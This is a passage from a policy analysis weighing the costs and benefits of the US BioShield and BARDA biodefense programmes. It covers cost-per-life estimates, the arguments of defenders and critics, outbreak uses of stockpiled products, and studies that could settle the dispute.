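Supporters usually defend BioShield as insurance, arguing that the money isn't wasted even if an attack never comes. The programme could still cost too much, but that depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows.

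A simple example shows how much depends on that chance. In 2026, Congress provided about $2.9 billion for BioShield, BARDA's development work and the stockpile combined. Suppose this spending prepares the country for one type of attack, which would kill 100,000 people without countermeasures and 50,000 with them.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Lives saved per year, on average | Cost per life saved | Chance of no attack in 22 years |
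|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | $5.8 million | 80% |
| 1 in 200 | 250 | $11.6 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $58 million | 98% |

American agencies commonly value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new rules. By that standard, the programme is well worth its cost in the first row, roughly worth it in the second and far too expensive in the third. In every row, the most likely outcome is no attack in the 22 years since the BioShield Act. The absence of attacks is therefore equally weak as evidence that the threat was exaggerated or that the programme deterred anyone.

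The stockpile could also deter attacks. A terrorist who expects the country to have enough anthrax vaccine may decide that an anthrax attack is not worth the trouble. But the terrorist may instead choose another weapon, such as one of the nine listed threats that have no BioShield product. Deterrence also works only if the attacker knows about the stockpile and believes the medicines would reach people in time.

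### The case for the spending

Defenders of the programme point first to its products. Research!America (2025), an advocacy group for medical research, credits BARDA with 95 FDA approvals and with treatments for anthrax, Ebola and radiation exposure. Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2025 Appropriations Request* (2024) credits BioShield with supporting 30 products over the previous decade. The alliance represents companies with an interest in the spending, though its argument may still be correct. Many of these products have no other large customer, and ASPR warns that some could disappear if there isn't enough money to keep buying them for the stockpile.

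Some products have also been used, mostly in outbreaks and accidents. According to ASPR, responders in recent years have used eight BioShield-funded products, two vaccines and six treatments, against mpox, Ebola and botulism. In 2024, a Louisiana patient with a rare form of anthrax that affects welders received an antibody treatment from the stockpile and recovered. Antibiotics and other care also contributed, so it is uncertain how much the antibody treatment helped.

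The response to the September 2025 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows the value and limits of having products ready. American officials sent stockpiled tests, which kept testing going until other supplies arrived, and released doses of the antibody treatment Inmazeb. Of the 64 people with confirmed or probable infections, 45 died. These totals don't show how many more would have died without the treatment, especially since some patients may have died before it arrived.

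Defenders also argue that the programme improves ordinary medicine. Hospitals can use its burn treatments and new antibiotics every day, and a flexible vaccine technology may be useful against a disease that is not on any threat list. These benefits would be a return on the money even if no attack came. But the more ordinary customers a product has, the weaker the case that it needed a government guarantee.

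### The case against it

The Congressional Research Service gave three reasons why Congress might stop funding BioShield. Lawmakers might conclude that the risk of an attack no longer justified the cost, that ordinary purchasing could work as well or better, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

The second objection is hard to dismiss for products that were already on sale, such as the older anthrax vaccine, which a normal stockpile contract could have bought. It is much less persuasive for the five unapproved products from the first decade, because their makers had little reason to finish them without a promised buyer.

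Critics can also question whether the purchases would work when needed. The newer smallpox vaccine reached the stockpile, but millions of doses expired before the 2022 mpox outbreak. Regulators approved tecovirimat, but it did not help patients with mpox recover faster. If problems like these halved the number of lives saved in the example above, the cost per life saved would double.

The number of approvals cannot settle the dispute, though it is the figure defenders use most. In 2025, BioShield and BARDA's development programme had $1.84 billion between them, or $184 million for each of the year's ten newly licensed products. That seems cheap for a new medicine, but emergency money helped pay for some of the ten, work on them began years earlier, and a test or a new use for an old product may cost much less than a drug. The calculation also leaves out the value of keeping an existing vaccine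 factory open.

### Evidence that could separate them

Some of the disagreement is about how likely an attack is, which no study will settle. Homeland Security could still narrow the disagreement by publishing a range of probabilities for broad groups of threats. If every figure in the range justified the spending, critics would have to dispute the estimate. Defenders would have to explain why Congress should rely on the highest figure if only that one justified it.

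Officials could test other parts of the dispute more easily by holding unannounced exercises and counting how many people receive a dummy pill in the time an anthrax patient would have to start treatment. If a city needed to reach a million people in two days and reached 300,000, an estimate that assumed full delivery would be more than three times the actual benefit. The exercise would also show whether to spend additional money on medicine or on staff to hand it out.

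Outbreaks can show whether the medicines work in people, if researchers have a trial ready before the first patient appears. During a Marburg outbreak in Ethiopia in late 2025, HHS approved the release of up to 2,500 doses of an experimental vaccine that BARDA was funding. The trial began less than four weeks after officials confirmed the first cases, and researchers vaccinated 527 people. It produced data on safety and immune response, but the outbreak ended with too few infections to show whether the vaccine protects people. It may take several outbreaks to find out, so the same trial plan should be ready for each one.

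The most useful comparison still missing is between companies that narrowly won BARDA's support and those that narrowly missed it. Reviewers could follow both groups for ten years and count how many products reached approval, stayed on the market and would be available in an emergency. The groups would be small, and BARDA might have turned some companies away for reasons that also made them likely to fail. But if the companies that missed out finished their products almost as often, BARDA would mostly be paying for work that would have happened anyway. If they usually failed to finish them, BARDA's defenders would have much better evidence than a total of 110 approvals.
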